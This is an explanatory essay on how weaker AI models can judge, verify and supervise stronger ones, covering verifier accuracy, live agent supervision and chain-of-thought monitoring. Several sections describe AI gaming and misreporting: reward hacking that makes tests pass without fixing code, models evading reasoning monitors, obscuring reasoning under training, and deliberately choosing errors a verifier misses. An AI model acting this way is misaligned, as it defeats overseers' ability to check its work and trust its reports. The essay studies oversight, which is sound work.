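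Without reliable grades, an operator can't tell how strict to make a verifier. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports preliminary figures for Llama-3.3-70B as a judge of research proposals. With a standard prompt, the model caught 5.4% of the proposals experts considered unsound and passed all the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. Choosing between these prompts requires knowing roughly how many proposals are unsound, and an operator without reliable grades doesn't know that.

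### When the target changes

A working predictor may fail when the operator replaces the target. Suppose it has learned to look for arithmetic slips and contradictions, and the new target rarely makes them. Its detection rate could then drop from 68% to 17% without warning. In the workload example, the number of flags would fall from 82 to 56, which would look like an improvement in the target.

Checking a random sample of the approved answers would expose the problem, but this again requires reviewers who can recognise the errors. In a sample of 200, they would find about nine errors instead of three or four.

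A new kind of task causes similar trouble. The probes on question embeddings, for example, transferred poorly between datasets. Features that marked a question as risky on the old tasks may be common and harmless on the new ones. Recalibrating the probabilities doesn't help if the predictor no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Supervising agents while they work

Agents give a monitor more evidence than a single answer does, because they take many steps and leave a record of each. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested supervisors on agents that did office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the action with another, but it could do this only once per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail.

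To measure the supervisor's effect, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before the intervention, let the agent continue five times with the supervisor's action and five times with its own, and took the difference in success rates. They used 62 runs that reliably failed and 25 that reliably succeeded.

| Supervisor | Gain in success rate on failing runs (points) | Succeeding runs interrupted |
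|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, did about as well as the best supervisor. All five supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed mainly in how well they chose when to step in and what to substitute. The two best also wrote the most reasoning before each decision.

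A supervisor doesn't need to be able to do the whole task. In a second test, models saw a complete failed run and chose one action to repair it. Two of the models couldn't see the photographs and QR codes included in some tasks, but they still did at least as well as the average model on those tasks. In about half of the failed runs on those tasks, the agent had never opened an attachment, and the supervisor could often fix the run just by making the agent open one.

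However, these results don't show that a weak supervisor can oversee a strong agent. The agents were all deliberately small models. The strongest produced 18 of the 25 successful runs, and the three weaker ones produced all the failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of those three and probably produced most of the failing runs, so as a supervisor it was often correcting its own mistakes. A stronger agent might read every document and then misapply a rule in a way that the supervisor would also accept.

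Failing runs were far more common in the test than they would be in most real uses. If 50 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, DeepSeek's results suggest that it would rescue about 22 of them and interrupt about 114 runs that would have succeeded. In this simulation the interruptions did almost no harm, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. They could do much more harm where a wrong replacement action causes lasting damage.

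Skill at judging finished work may not carry over to live supervision. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing runs when it knew that they had failed, raising the success rate by 45.2 points. When it supervised the same runs live, it raised the rate by only 30.6 points. It tended to step in early and have the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

### Reading the target's reasoning

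Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and operators can show this text to a monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking on programming tasks. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, for example by making the tests pass without fixing the program. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini effectively, and monitors that read the reasoning could do far better than those that saw only actions and outputs.

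This is direct evidence that weaker models can monitor stronger ones for misconduct, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes. A model that is about to bypass a test may write down its plan, and a monitor can recognise the plan even if it couldn't fix the program itself. A model that makes an honest mistake writes no such plan, only reasoning that seems to support the wrong answer. Earlier results on such mistakes are mixed. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained ranked answers better when it read the full response, but the small raters in *Justified or Just Convincing?* became worse at rejecting wrong answers after the target model's preference training.

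Overseers may also lose access to informative reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies, calls this access a new and fragile opportunity. In a post on whether models can control their written reasoning, OpenAI says this reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but warns that this may change.

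In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors. The evidence comes mostly from tests that instructed the models to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI concludes that it also needs auditing methods that don't rely on reading the model's reasoning.

Training can make a model's reasoning harder or easier to monitor. Baker and colleagues warn that it may encourage models to obscure their reasoning, while *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studies training that has the opposite effect.

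### Honest errors and answers made to pass

Most of the detection rates in this field were measured on unintentional errors, which don't depend on what is checking the answers. The rates no longer apply once a process selects answers for passing the check.

This can happen without any intent by the target. Suppose a target is right on half of its attempts at some hard problems, and a verifier approves every right answer and 32% of the wrong ones. An operator who keeps asking for new attempts until the verifier approves one will get a wrong answer 24% of the time. That is much better than 50%, but the verifier has already approved every remaining error, so running it again would catch few or none. The operator needs a different check to find the rest.

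Training a target to win a verifier's approval has a more lasting effect because it changes the target's future answers. The target may learn to be right more often, to make errors the verifier misses, or both. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

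A target that intends to hide an error could choose a kind that the verifier is likely to miss, so the verifier's detection rate on its weakest kind of error matters more than its average rate. Suppose a verifier catches none of one rare kind of error, which makes up 5% of honest mistakes, and 95% of every other kind. It would catch about 90% of honest mistakes, but none of the errors from a target that used only the rare kind.

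Deliberate errors aren't always harder to catch than honest mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted few of the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend, but a model that knew more about its checker, or had practised against it, might fool it more often. Results on honest mistakes, including Canale and Soulis's, can't establish how well a monitor would catch such a model's errors.

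### Whether to rely on a weaker monitor

Weaker monitors are useful mostly because they help reviewers make better use of limited time. Suppose reviewers can check 100 of the 1,000 answers in the workload example. If they choose at random, they will find about 5 of the 50 errors. If they instead check the 56 answers flagged at the 17% detection rate and 44 random answers from the rest, they will find about 10. The random checks also give them some chance of noticing if the verifier stops working. A weak monitor may do much better than this when the evidence of a problem is easy to see, such as an unopened document or a written plan to cheat.

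The case against using a weaker monitor is that operators may stop checking the answers it approves. A verifier with a 17% detection rate would then leave 41 or 42 of 50 errors in place, and the low number of flags would make the system look safe. This is most likely on work that people find hard to grade, which is also where a weaker monitor is most tempting.

Both arguments hold, but they apply to different uses. A weaker monitor is worth having if it only points people or tools to answers they can reliably check. It is a poor basis for letting the stronger model act alone, especially where one missed error could do serious and irreversible harm. In the example, finding 10 errors instead of 5 still leaves 40 undetected. If no strong check exists for such an action, the safer choice is to withhold it or limit the damage it can do.
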